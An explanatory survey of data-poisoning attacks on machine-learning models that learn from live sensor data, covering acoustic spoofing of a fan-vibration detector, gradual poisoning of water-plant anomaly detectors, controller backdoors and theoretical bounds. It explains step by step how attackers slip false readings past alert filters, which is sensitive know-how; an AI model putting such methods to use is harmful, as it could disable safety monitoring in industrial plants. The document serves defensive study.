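# Security risks of training machine-learning models on live data from deployed devices

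## How does a model learn from the data its devices send back, and where can that go wrong?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Training usually ends before the model goes into service, but some models keep learning afterwards. The organisation that trains such a model, called the operator here, collects readings from vehicles, factory machines, wearables or household devices and keeps adjusting the parameters to fit them. These readings form a data stream, which is data that arrives continuously and in order rather than as one finished dataset.

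The devices often sit in places the operator does not control, and anyone who can influence what they report can influence the model. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from four countries, starts from the premise that models take their decision rules from data, so manipulating the data can change the rules. How much an attacker can do depends on the route a reading takes to the model.

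### From the sensor to the model

Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026), in *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, monitored vibration in a pilot dairy plant. They fixed a small wireless sensor node on top of a rotary valve that the plant had been replacing every year regardless of its condition. The node's accelerometer measures movement along three axes about 3,400 times a second. Software on the node cuts the signal into frames of 1,024 samples, roughly 0.3 seconds each, removes the effect of gravity and computes a frequency spectrum. It also computes summary figures, such as the peak acceleration and the average strength of the vibration on each axis. The models trained on these summary figures rather than the raw signal. The summaries were imperfect because between 2.3% and 7.3% of the peak values, depending on the axis, had hit the limit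 of the accelerometer's range.

The device must then send its reading to the operator. *Addressing Gap between Training Data and Deployed Environment by On-Device Learning* (Sunaga, Kondo and Matsutani, 2022) reports that a similar battery-powered node would send 2,048 bytes per measurement for the raw signal, 1,024 for the spectrum and 20 for the verdict alone. When the node took measurements at least once a minute, radio transmission dominated the energy use of every design except the one that sent only the verdict. This creates steady pressure to send less data, which leaves the operator with less to inspect later.

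The dairy node sent its data over Bluetooth to a small computer inside the plant. Larger installations put a gateway between the sensors and a cloud service. Boadu, Kyei and colleagues (2026), in *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge*, built such a system on Amazon's cloud, using synthetic sensor data and a rented virtual machine in place of the factory gateway. Software on the gateway classifies each reading. It forwards suspected anomalies at once and compresses normal readings into periodic summaries, which cut traffic from 63.6 to 7.2 kilobytes per 200 readings. The gateway encrypts what it sends, and the cloud service keeps the data in encrypted, versioned storage and deletes it after 90 days to control cost. Encryption protects the data in transit but can't show whether the sensor measured anything real. Because of the 90-day limit, an investigator who becomes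 suspicious in the fifth month will find the earliest readings gone.

Only some of the stored data is used for training. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 70 works on learning inside very small devices, describes two rules that govern selection. An admission condition determines whether a new reading enters a buffer, and a trigger condition determines when the learning procedure runs on the buffer's contents. An attacker who knows the admission condition knows what a false reading has to look like to get into the buffer.

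Many models also need a label for each example, such as "normal" or "anomalous". The dairy had no accepted standard for when a valve counts as worn, so Mhapsekar and colleagues wrote a rule that labelled a record anomalous if its combined vibration strength was 0.5 or lower. That threshold was almost exactly the median, and the rule marked 578 of 1,287 records as anomalous. Their best model agreed with the rule on every test record, but this perfect score does not show whether the model can detect wear. The rule also creates a security risk, because it computes the label from the reading, so anyone who can alter the reading can also set the label.

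The last steps are training the new model and releasing it. These take time, and the old model keeps making predictions until the new one is released. The dairy study trained its models once, and Boadu and colleagues leave automatic retraining to future work, so neither system yet updates its model automatically with new readings.

### The update rule

What closes the loop is a small piece of arithmetic. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, give its basic form:

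θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − β ∇L(Sₜ; θₜ)

In words, the new parameters equal the old parameters minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss on the new batch.

- θₜ stands for the parameters before the update, and θₜ₊₁ for the parameters after it.
- Sₜ is the batch of new examples, which may be a single reading.
- L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on that batch.
- ∇L is the gradient. It has one entry for each parameter, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.
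- β is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has one parameter, its estimate of a valve's normal vibration level, currently 0.50. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the reading. A reading of 0.60 gives a gradient of −0.20, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate moves to 0.52. The result is the same whether the 0.60 came from an ageing bearing or from somebody tapping on the casing, because the update rule doesn't include the reading's source. Any protection therefore has to come from outside the rule.

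Online learning updates the model each time a new example or small batch arrives, so a false reading affects the model immediately. Periodic retraining instead trains a new model on stored recent data, for instance every night or every week. A false reading then has no effect until the next run, which gives the operator some time to find it among thousands of others.

A model can also learn on the device itself. The node that Sunaga and colleagues built runs on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a controller with 264 kibibytes of memory. It holds four small neural networks that together form an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal behaviour and raises an alert when readings depart from it. In training mode, all four networks score each new spectrum, and the one that fits it best adjusts its weights. (The formula is related to the one above, but adapted to keep only one reading in memory at a time.)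 The node then transmits a 20-byte result and goes back to sleep. A technician can switch training on with a button, or a drift-detecting algorithm can do it automatically. The model then learns to treat whatever the sensor is picking up as normal, even if the machine is already faulty or somebody is shaking it. The operator receives only the results and has no copy of the readings the model learned from. Pavan and colleagues add that nobody can test the adapted model before it starts work, since it does not exist until the device has learned in the field. Federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send only model updates to a server, lies between this and central training.

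### Why operators update at all

The reason to keep learning from live data despite the risk is concept drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation the model has to learn. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of methods for detecting such change, includes ageing machinery among its examples. Maintenance can also cause drift. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) considers a ship whose crew replaces a motor's cooling fans. If the new fans are weaker, the motor runs hotter than the old model predicts, so a healthy motor looks faulty. If they are better, the motor runs cooler, and the model can miss the early signs of overheating.

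Drift can come from a machine's surroundings even when the machine itself has not changed. Sunaga and colleagues trained detectors on a cooling fan in an office, then tested them beside a ventilation fan. The detectors that could not retrain did not recognise the cooling fan's ordinary top speed as normal, but the one that retrained on the spot did.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated 3,933 deployments with abrupt, gradual and recurring drift. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the choice of retraining policy changed accuracy after the drift by 15 to 55 percentage points. Retraining on a fixed schedule, the usual industrial default, beat retraining triggered by an alarm when the drift was abrupt or gradual, but lost to it when old conditions kept coming back. When the model also updated on every example, adding scheduled or triggered retraining made no practical difference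 in any of 54 comparisons. These results hold for a simple linear model that receives the correct label immediately after each prediction, and few factory sensors can supply such immediate labels.

The same study shows that a model does not always get worse when its data drifts. Dasari rejected a pump-sensor dataset because the model scored above 99.97% both before and after the injected drift. In a set of payment records, 190 of 428 input features had shifted, yet the model did not consistently get worse. An operator who retrained in either case would take on the risk of poisoning for little or no gain. Retraining also costs money, and *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between that cost and the cost of a stale model's mistakes.

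Methods for handling drift usually try to adapt the model quickly and let outdated knowledge go. Continual learning instead trains the model on a sequence of tasks or periods while trying to keep what it learned earlier. Pavan and colleagues give the example of a headset that reads brain signals and has to learn new commands without losing the old ones. Ordinary training tends to overwrite the old ones, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is the replay buffer, a small store of old examples that the operator mixes into each new round of training. Replay can go wrong even without an attacker. In noisy industrial streams, according to *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), simple replay often leads models to fit random fluctuations instead of real changes in the process.

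### Data poisoning and its aims

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model learns. The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that the US standards agency NIST publishes as AI 100-2. It defines poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. It distinguishes this from evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong.

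With live device data, a single false reading can be used for both evasion and poisoning, because the model often makes a prediction on a reading and then trains on it. Evasion alone leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next genuine reading gets the answer it would have had anyway, whereas poisoning changes the parameters, so genuine readings may get wrong answers long after the attacker has left.

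Vassilev and colleagues sort data poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model in general, for instance until a vibration monitor raises so many false alarms that staff switch it off. It usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning causes a chosen error on a few inputs, such as classifying one failing pump's vibration as healthy, and leaves the model's other outputs largely unaffected. A backdoor is a planted association that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular burst of vibration that silences the alarm. It is harder to carry out because the attacker has to influence the training data and later present the trigger to the working model.

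Real cases do not always fit the taxonomy's categories. Its industrial example concerns detectors that monitor control systems for attacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drifting signals. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals that a corrupted sensor would give, so that the detector later ignores the real attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an availability attack, though making the detector miss one planned attack looks closer to causing a chosen error.

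### Threat models

Whether an attack is plausible depends on its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The NIST taxonomy describes three levels of attacker knowledge. White-box attackers know the model, its parameters and its training method. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the system and use only its ordinary interfaces. Gray-box attackers fall in between; they might know the model's design but not its parameters. Researchers study white-box attackers mainly to find the worst case, so a high success rate for a white-box attack does not reliably predict what a stranger with access to a single sensor could do.

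What the attacker can change matters at least as much. An attacker may control the readings but not the labels, which the taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning and considers realistic where labelling happens elsewhere. The dairy's rule derives labels from the readings, so an attacker who controls the readings could change the labels too. Other attackers might alter the training code or the model itself.

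Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, identify three places where an attacker can get in, which are the device, the nearby computer that holds the replay buffer, and the cloud, where updates are combined. The NSA guidance lists maliciously modified data as a risk at every stage from collection to operation, and calls for another check each time new data enters the model. Only an automatic check could keep up with a node that can learn from a new reading every second. The table follows the vibration reading through its stages.

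| Stage | What happens to the reading | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The sensor samples the vibration and computes summary figures | The vibration itself, the sensor's mounting or its software |
| Transmission | The node sends the figures to a gateway | Messages on an unprotected link, or the identity of the sender |
| Intake | The gateway filters and compresses | The filter's settings, so that some readings never arrive |
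| Storage | The operator keeps the records for a set period | Stored values, timestamps or deletion dates |
| Selection | An admission rule picks examples for training | The mix of examples, by sending readings that pass the rule or by editing the replay buffer |
| Labelling | A person or a rule marks the example | The label, directly or through the reading that determines it |
| Training | The update rule moves the parameters | The training code, the learning rate or, in federated learning, a device's update |
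| Release | The new model replaces the old one | The model file, or the moment at which it goes into service |

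## How can a false sensor reading become part of the model?

An attacker can change what a model learns from a sensor by disturbing the sensor or the thing it measures, without breaking into a computer. In 2024, Japanese researchers did this with a loudspeaker while an anomaly detector was learning the vibration of a cooling fan. The detector then classified a faulty fan as normal.

### A fault that the detector learned as normal

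Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, attacked the type of detector that Sunaga and colleagues had built for vibration monitoring. Each of the detector's small neural networks is an autoencoder, which compresses its input, here the frequency spectrum of the vibration, into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Training adjusts the network until it rebuilds normal readings accurately. A reading unlike anything in the training data comes out distorted. The detector uses the size of the distortion, called the reconstruction error, as its anomaly score and reports "abnormal" if the score exceeds a threshold.

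The detector has several of these networks as sub-models, ideally one for each operating mode of the machine, because one very small network may not represent every kind of normal vibration. It uses only the smallest of their errors to decide whether a vibration is normal.

A drift detector determines how many sub-models there are. It keeps the average of the readings a sub-model learned from, and a running average of the readings that have arrived since. When the machine changes mode, the running average moves away from the training average. Once the distance passes a limit, the software creates a new sub-model and trains it on the new readings. This needs very little memory, because the device can update an average with each reading and then discard the reading. It is also convenient for the user, who starts a training phase after installation, runs the machine through its modes and then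 switches to detection, without supervising what the sub-models learn.

To test what happens when training readings are false, Ino and colleagues glued two identical fans together, attached a weight to a blade of the upper fan and fixed one accelerometer on top. Running only the lower fan gave the healthy state, and running only the upper one gave the fault. They used the same sensor for both states because individual accelerometers differ even within one product line.

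Earlier research had shown that sound of the right pitch can falsify the output of this kind of accelerometer. In the fan experiment, changing the sound's pitch and loudness changed the position and height of a false peak in the spectrum, which was enough to imitate the peak from the unbalanced blade.

The attack took place entirely during the training phase. A first sub-model learned the healthy fan's vibration while the fan ran. Then the researchers switched on the loudspeaker. The fan was still healthy, but its measured spectrum now resembled the faulty fan's. The running average shifted, the drift detector registered a change, and the software opened a second sub-model and trained it on the false readings. The researchers then switched the sound off.

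In the detection phase, the detector classified both the healthy fan and the faulty fan as normal. It missed the fault because the poisoned sub-model rebuilt the faulty fan's vibration with an error below the threshold. In a control run without the sound, the same design reported the faulty fan as abnormal.

Ino and colleagues showed the attack changing the detection result for only one fault in one laboratory rig. They give no error rates, set the alert threshold by hand, and ran the detection software on a PC rather than on the device. The full attack used audible sound, which somebody nearby could have heard. In a separate test, ultrasound also disturbed the sensor, but more weakly. An attacker would also have to know in advance what the fault's vibration looks like, because the poisoned sub-model hides only the pattern it learned.

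More generally, a drift detector can correctly register a change in the readings without having any information about its cause, as happened here. The same group had earlier fooled a detector that used a single network, where false and genuine readings shape the same parameters. With several sub-models, the false readings can train a separate one and leave the healthy one intact, so no rise in false alarms reveals the attack. A user who knew that the fan had only one normal mode and checked the number of sub-models would have found one too many, but the scenario assumes that nobody checks. A cryptographic signature would not have helped either, because the genuine sensor produced the false reading.

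In this design, an attacker can corrupt the model only during the training phase. If the software could create new sub-models during normal service, an attacker could corrupt the model at any time. The software could then also learn genuine faults as new operating modes, even without an attacker.

### One sensor and a patient attacker

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues say they were the first to poison periodically retrained neural-network detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks.

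The attacker in this scenario controls one sensor, such as the level gauge on a water tank. They might have replaced or reprogrammed it, influenced it from outside, or sent false data down its cable. Both the plant's controller and the detector receive the false value. The attacker wants to eventually report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. An unpoisoned detector would raise an alert because the reported level would not fit the pattern of levels, flows and pump states it had learned. The attacker must first get the detector to learn a different pattern.

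The filter on the training data makes this hard. Only readings that raise no alert go into the next retraining, so the attacker can't simply send the final false reading and wait for the model to learn it. Each false reading has to be close enough to the current model's reconstruction to pass, and each retraining then moves the reconstruction a little closer to the final false reading. If the poisoning goes too far, the model may start raising alerts on genuine data, which staff would investigate. When this happened in the experiments, the attack program added clean sequences until the false alarms stopped.

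Kravchik and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for a set of false sequences P that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(Xₐ; w*(P)), subject to g(P) ≤ τ and g(V) ≤ τ

- Xₐ is the planned attack, the series of readings that must eventually pass unnoticed.
- w*(P) stands for the detector's parameters after it has retrained on its usual data plus P.
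- L is the reconstruction error on the planned attack.
- g is the error that the detector compares with its alert threshold τ.
- V is a set of genuine normal readings.

Under the two conditions, neither the false sequences nor normal operation may raise an alert. P affects L only through the retraining, so the attacker has the difficult task of predicting how a sequence will affect a model that does not exist yet.

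Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways of solving this. In the simpler one, interpolation, the attacker knows both the normal signal and the planned attack, so the program tries a sequence halfway between them. If that would raise an alert, it tries a smaller step. If not, it adds the sequence to the training data, retrains the detector and takes the next step from there, until the planned attack itself no longer raises an alert. The other, back-gradient optimisation, calculates how a small change to a false sequence would alter the detector's error on the planned attack after retraining. It does this by running the training steps backwards, which requires detailed knowledge of how the detector learns.

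Both methods have to produce long stretches of signal. The detector examines overlapping windows of consecutive readings, so a single false value appears in many windows and has to look plausible in each.

### Results on the water data

Most of the experiments used recordings rather than a running plant. The SWaT recordings come from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore and cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's level reading. Because the recordings from the attack days contain only the spoofed values, they recreated the attacks by altering stretches of normal data. BATADAL comes from a simulated water distribution network, and WADI comes from a physical testbed for water distribution.

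Two detector settings, sequence length and alert threshold, accounted for most of the difference in the results. Sequence length is the number of consecutive readings in each window, and the alert threshold is the error above which the detector raises an alert. All signals were scaled to a range of 1, so at the default threshold of 0.2, an error must exceed a fifth of a sensor's range to raise an alert. The table gives the average number of false sequences that interpolation needed before the planned attack raised no alert.

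| Planned attack | Threshold | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, four abrupt false levels (attacks 7, 32, 33 and 36) | 0.2 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 5–35 | 5–32 |
| SWaT, slowly rising false level (attack 3) | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| SWaT, slowly falling false level (attack 16) | 0.1 | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| SWaT, abrupt false low level (attack 31) | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
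| BATADAL, false low level | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| WADI, false reading that raises chemical dosing | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | failed |

Poisoning was easy in almost every case with a window of two readings. Longer windows generally made it harder, though not evenly. At a threshold of 0.2, the two slow attacks, 3 and 16, needed only one or two false sequences at every window length, because a slowly changing level produces little error. Halving the threshold to 0.1 stopped attack 16 at every length above two, but attack 3 still succeeded at all four lengths.

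The default threshold seems to favor the attacker. On the full SWaT data, Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be set as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. An operator who used that threshold would have faced a weaker attack than most results in the table indicate.

Neither method was better throughout. On SWaT, interpolation succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and window length, and the gradient method succeeded in 20. On WADI, interpolation usually needed three or fewer sequences, while the gradient method needed 18 to 135. But the gradient method succeeded at a window length of 30, where interpolation failed.

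Time may be the attacker's main problem, and the counts don't measure it directly. The model must learn from each false sequence before the next one can work. If the operator retrains once a week, 35 sequences would take about eight months. In that time, the plant's own drift could undo some of the attacker's progress, and a person might notice the odd readings. In tests on artificial sine-wave signals, the attack often needed several times as much false data as the detector's original training set contained.

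All these results also assume a white-box attacker. The researchers relaxed that assumption in tests on the artificial signals. The poison often still worked when the detector used a different version of the update rule from the one the attacker had prepared for. In their results table, the gradient method beat the expected detector in 16 settings, and the same poison succeeded in 13 of those with one alternative rule and in 9 with another. (The paper's text gives these as 40% and 28%, apparently because it counts each of the 16 twice.) When the defender used a different kind of neural network, the poison failed in all 70 tests. It lowered that network's error on the planned attack, but not enough to hide the attack.

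### A plant that reacts

In a working plant, unlike in a recording, a false reading affects other readings. If a level gauge reports a false value, the controller opens or closes a valve, which changes other levels and flows, and the detector receives those readings too. The attacker then has to keep all the readings plausible while controlling only one of them.

Kravchik and colleagues studied this safely using the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a benchmark. It has 41 measurements, and in this version twenty controllers keep it stable. The attacker wanted to force a shutdown by falsifying one sensor's readings. Preferably, the shutdown would happen after the false readings had stopped and in a different part of the plant from the sensor.

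In one of the attacks, the sensor overstates the flow of liquid out of a vessel called the separator, so a controller partly closes the valve. Liquid builds up in the separator until the controllers settle into a new balance. When the false readings end, the sensor suddenly reports a much lower flow and the valve opens wide. The liquid floods the next vessel, and the high level there triggers the safety shutdown.

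Finding such attacks took a long search. The controllers compensated for small and medium falsifications, and large ones immediately triggered the safety alarms. The same falsification could cause a shutdown at one moment and not at another. Because the false readings disturbed the plant, they could shut the process down before the detector had learned anything from them. To deal with this, the researchers trained one extra model to predict how the other signals would respond to each false sequence, and another to predict whether the plant would shut down. The shutdown predictors used 518 to 19,537 simulated cases per attack.

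With these additions, interpolation succeeded in all four scenarios, after 4 to 11 false sequences. Without poisoning, the attacks had set off between 73 and 349 alerts. After poisoning, three set off none, and the fourth set off alerts only immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. The gradient method was too unpredictable on this plant, so the researchers left it out of the simulator tests.

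In the simulation, the plant's reactions did not prevent poisoning, even with one sensor and a detector that used windows of 20 readings. But the attacker had a perfect copy of the plant to practise on and could crash that copy thousands of times. An attacker learning by trial and error on the real plant would cause shutdowns long before getting it right. Kravchik and colleagues conclude that tests on static recordings do not predict what happens in a plant that reacts.

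### The mitigations they tested

Lowering the alert threshold was the most direct defence. In one SWaT attack studied in detail, the attacker needed more false sequences as the threshold fell, and below a certain point the attack became impossible. However, a threshold set below the plant's ordinary variation would cause constant false alarms.

Lengthening the window from a single reading to 40 readings lowered the average F1 score on SWaT only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.824. Kravchik and colleagues used this score to measure detection. It combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that were correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

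They also ran two detectors side by side, with windows of 2 and 22 readings, and counted an alert from either one. For the larger of two planned falsifications, the attacker needed 8 false sequences against the short-window detector alone, 5 against the long-window detector alone, and 62 against the pair. For the smaller falsification, the pair raised the number from 5 or fewer to 12. Using both detectors made the attack longer and more conspicuous, but it still succeeded. This test used only artificial signals.

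### When no filter stands in the way

Few studies have followed up directly. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) also use SWaT, and note that corrupted training data for such detectors has been studied much less than evasion. They consider a detector that engineers train offline on archived records. Attack data enters the archive labelled "normal" because of a missing label, a careless file merge or a compromised database. No alert filter checks this data, so the attacker doesn't need to move gradually.

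Ozbek and colleagues trained eleven detectors this way and tested them on clean data. Adding attack records equal to 1% of the normal training data cut the F1 score of the best detector, an autoencoder that works on sequences, from 0.881 to 0.440. The scores of three detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell further, from 0.848–0.876 to 0.305–0.398. This makes sense because a single attack record in the training data gives any similar attack a close neighbour.

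Detectors that summarise the data as a whole were much steadier. A detector based on principal component analysis, which describes the data by its few main directions of variation, scored 0.813 on clean data and never lost more than 0.045, even with ten times as much contamination. One based on isolation forests, which separate unusual readings by random splits, had no measurable loss but scored only 0.733 on clean data. An operator who chose a detector only by its accuracy on clean data would probably have picked one of the fragile ones.

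This ranking supports only limited conclusions because the contamination consisted of ordinary attack records, not records designed to defeat a particular detector. The paper notes that earlier research had distorted detectors based on principal component analysis with poison made for the purpose. For most of the detectors, the random split could also put neighbouring moments of the same attack in both the training and test data, so the injected records may have closely resembled the test records.

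Models that forecast a quantity have the same vulnerability. In *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System* (2023), Zhu, Wen and colleagues attacked a linear model that predicts a power plant's hourly output from temperature, pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum. The model learned from a simulated stream of 9,568 historical records on a small embedded board of the kind that might be used at the edge of an electricity grid. The attack program picked the records that the current model predicted worst, then changed their measurements in the direction that increased the error.

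With 20% of the records poisoned, the mean squared error rose from about 0.0037 to about 0.04. On data scaled from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of 20% of the range instead of 6%. Zhu and colleagues say that errors in grid forecasts usually have to stay within 5% to be safe. But an attacker who can rewrite a fifth of the incoming records already has a lot of control, and the experiment had no working filter to reject the poisoned records.

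### Controllers, vehicles and robots

False readings can poison a machine's controller and change how the machine moves, as well as keep a poisoned detector from raising an alarm when it should. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, gave what they believed was the first analysis of poisoning attacks on controllers designed from data. They showed in simulation that small, well-chosen changes to recorded plant data could make such a controller unstable. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, attacked live readings instead. Their controllers, including one for a simulated quadrotor drone, repeatedly plan the next movements from recent data. Calculated false readings produced tracking errors about ten times as large as random noise did. Because such a controller uses only a short window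 of recent readings, the false ones soon drop out, which makes the attack closer to evasion than to lasting poisoning.

Engineers can check the collected data before they design a controller from it, and Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, showed how such a check can fail completely. They describe the plant with a standard linear model:

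xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

Here xₜ is the list of sensor readings at time t, uₜ is the control input, and wₜ is random disturbance. The matrix A describes how the plant evolves by itself, and B describes how the control inputs affect it. The engineer doesn't know A or B, so to check the data, they find the A and B that fit it best and use the remaining misfit as an anomaly score.

The attacker multiplies every reading by the same matrix T, which acts like a rotation or a reflection. The altered readings then fit another plant, with TAT⁻¹ in place of A and TB in place of B, exactly as well as the true readings fit the real one. In the simplest case, the attacker reverses the sign of every reading. The data then fit a plant whose inputs push in the opposite direction, so the engineer builds a controller that pushes the real plant the wrong way. Tightening the threshold helped against Kravchik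 and colleagues' attacks, but it would not help here because this attack does not change the score.

In a simulated suspension system, the attack raised the spectral radius, a measure of stability, from 0.924 to 2.674. Disturbances die out when this value is below 1 and grow with every time step when it is above 1. The anomaly score stayed at practically zero. An earlier attack that changed the data by a similar amount raised the spectral radius to only 1.234 and the anomaly score to about 22,000.

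Tsuboi and colleagues' assumptions heavily favour the attacker, who knows the true plant, the design method and the check, and alters all the state readings. The engineer has no prior knowledge of how the inputs act on the plant. This last assumption seems the weakest, since an engineer who knew which way an actuator pushes could immediately reject the sign-reversed data. The changes to the readings were also large, and the controller remained stable when the researchers penalised large changes strongly enough.

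Controllers can carry backdoors too. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026) describes an attack that poisons operational data so that the resulting controller overreacts to disturbances at one chosen frequency. A particular driving manoeuvre or specially made patches on the road can then trigger the backdoor. The trigger comes from the surroundings, so the attacker needs no access to the vehicle at that point.

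Research on vehicles also covers sensor attacks that could supply false training data. *SoK*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), surveys attacks on cars, ground robots and drones and traces how a sensor error spreads from perception to planning and then to control. They stress that an error reaches the physical world only under certain conditions. Those conditions matter less for poisoning, because a false reading that has no effect on the current journey can still be recorded, and a later model may train on it.

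An attacker can also corrupt a robot's training without tampering with its sensors. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts collision meshes, the shapes a simulator uses to calculate how objects touch. A robot trained in that simulator learns from false physics, and a check of its sensor readings would find nothing wrong.

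## Why does learning one step at a time give an attacker more room?

An attacker who poisons a live data stream can send a false reading, see how the model responds, and then choose what to send next and when. An attacker who poisons a finished dataset has to prepare every false example before training starts and can't replace one that doesn't work. They usually can't control the order of the examples either, because the training procedure shuffles them. Each update to a model learning from a stream also starts from the parameters left by the last one, so a false reading that would have raised an alert last week may pass today. Kravchik and colleagues' attacks on water-plant detectors relied on this cumulative effect.

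### A model with one number

The effect appears even in a model that is just one number, a running estimate of a sensor's normal level. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and every honest reading is exactly 0. The learning rate is 0.1, so each accepted reading moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that reading. (The loss is half the squared difference, which removes the factor of 2 in the earlier valve example.) To keep out large errors, the software accepts only readings within 1 of the current estimate.

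The software rejects a reading of 5, so an attacker who wants to raise the estimate does best by sending the highest reading it will accept, which is the current estimate plus 1. Each such reading raises the estimate by 0.1. If the attacker owns the only sensor, the estimate reaches 1 after 10 readings and 5 after 50, and it can keep rising without limit. The software rejects none of these readings because the range it accepts moves with the estimate.

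Honest readings pull the estimate back. When the estimate is m, an honest reading lowers it by 0.1m. If the attacker supplies a share p of the readings, the average change per reading is

0.1p − 0.1(1 − p)m

which is zero when m = p/(1 − p). An attacker with 10% of the readings therefore pushes the estimate to about 0.11, and one with 30% pushes it to about 0.43. They get at least 97% of the way there within 50 readings, and persisting for another year gains them nothing on average.

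At 50% the formula gives 1, which puts the honest readings at the edge of the filter. Once the estimate rises above 1, the software rejects every honest reading as an outlier and learns only from the attacker's.

An attacker with a smaller share can still reach that point by luck, because the formula only describes an average. If 30% of the readings are false, six false ones in a row would move the estimate from 0.43 to 1.03. The chance that any given reading starts such a run is about 1 in 1,400, so it will eventually happen in a long stream. At 10%, it would take nine in a row, and the chance of that is one in a billion. A lower learning rate makes these runs rarer because more false readings have to occur in a row.

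### The general result

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the general version for data with any number of dimensions. Their detector keeps the centre of the normal data and raises an alert for anything farther away than a fixed radius. Engineers had already used this kind of detector on computer networks, wireless sensor networks and jet-engine vibration.

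Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, which is how far the centre has moved towards the attacker's goal, counted in radii. They prove that the best false point lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the goal. In the one-number model, that is the estimate plus 1. If the attacker controls all the data, then after i false points

D = i/n

where n is the number of points the detector effectively remembers. A learning rate of 0.1 corresponds to n = 10.

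A detector that never discards old points is much harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. If it starts with n clean points, i false ones can move its centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Starting from 10 clean points, an attacker would need at least 1,474 false ones to move the centre by five radii, compared with 50 for a detector that discards old points. But a detector that keeps every point also can't keep up with concept drift, which was the reason for updating it.

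Kloft and Laskov tried a cleverer rule for forgetting stored points, in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour so that the stored data stay varied. In simulations the attacker still advanced at a steady rate, and with high-dimensional data the attack went faster than it did against the simple rule.

Limiting the attacker's share of the data does help. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν (the p of the example), the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), no matter how long the attack lasts. The proof assumes that the detector keeps accepting the honest points. Kloft and Laskov also give a slightly looser limit for a detector that rejects some honest points, provided it returns to a safe state when false alarms become too frequent.

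In a test of the limit on recorded web traffic with 20 kinds of attack, the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack, the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%, and in simulation that attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. These shares are fairly small because the malicious requests lay less than a fifth of a radius outside the normal region. Moving the centre by half a radius would take a third of the data.

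An attacker's share of the device data depends largely on how the operator organises training. If every pump has its own model, an attacker who controls a pump's only sensor supplies 100% of the data, and the limit doesn't apply. That share falls to 0.1% if a thousand pumps contribute equally to one model. Pooling has drawbacks, though, because individual sensors differ, as Ino and colleagues found with their accelerometers, and a successful attack on a shared model affects every pump.

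### Which readings are worth falsifying

Kloft and Laskov's attacker only adds points. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, gave the attacker a budget instead, allowing changes to at most K examples anywhere in the stream, and asked which ones to change. The answer depends on when the attacker needs the model to be wrong, so they defined two settings:

- In the semi-online setting, only the model at the end of the stream matters. An operator might train on a day's data and release the result in the evening.
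- In the fully-online setting, the model is in use while it learns, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible over the whole stream.

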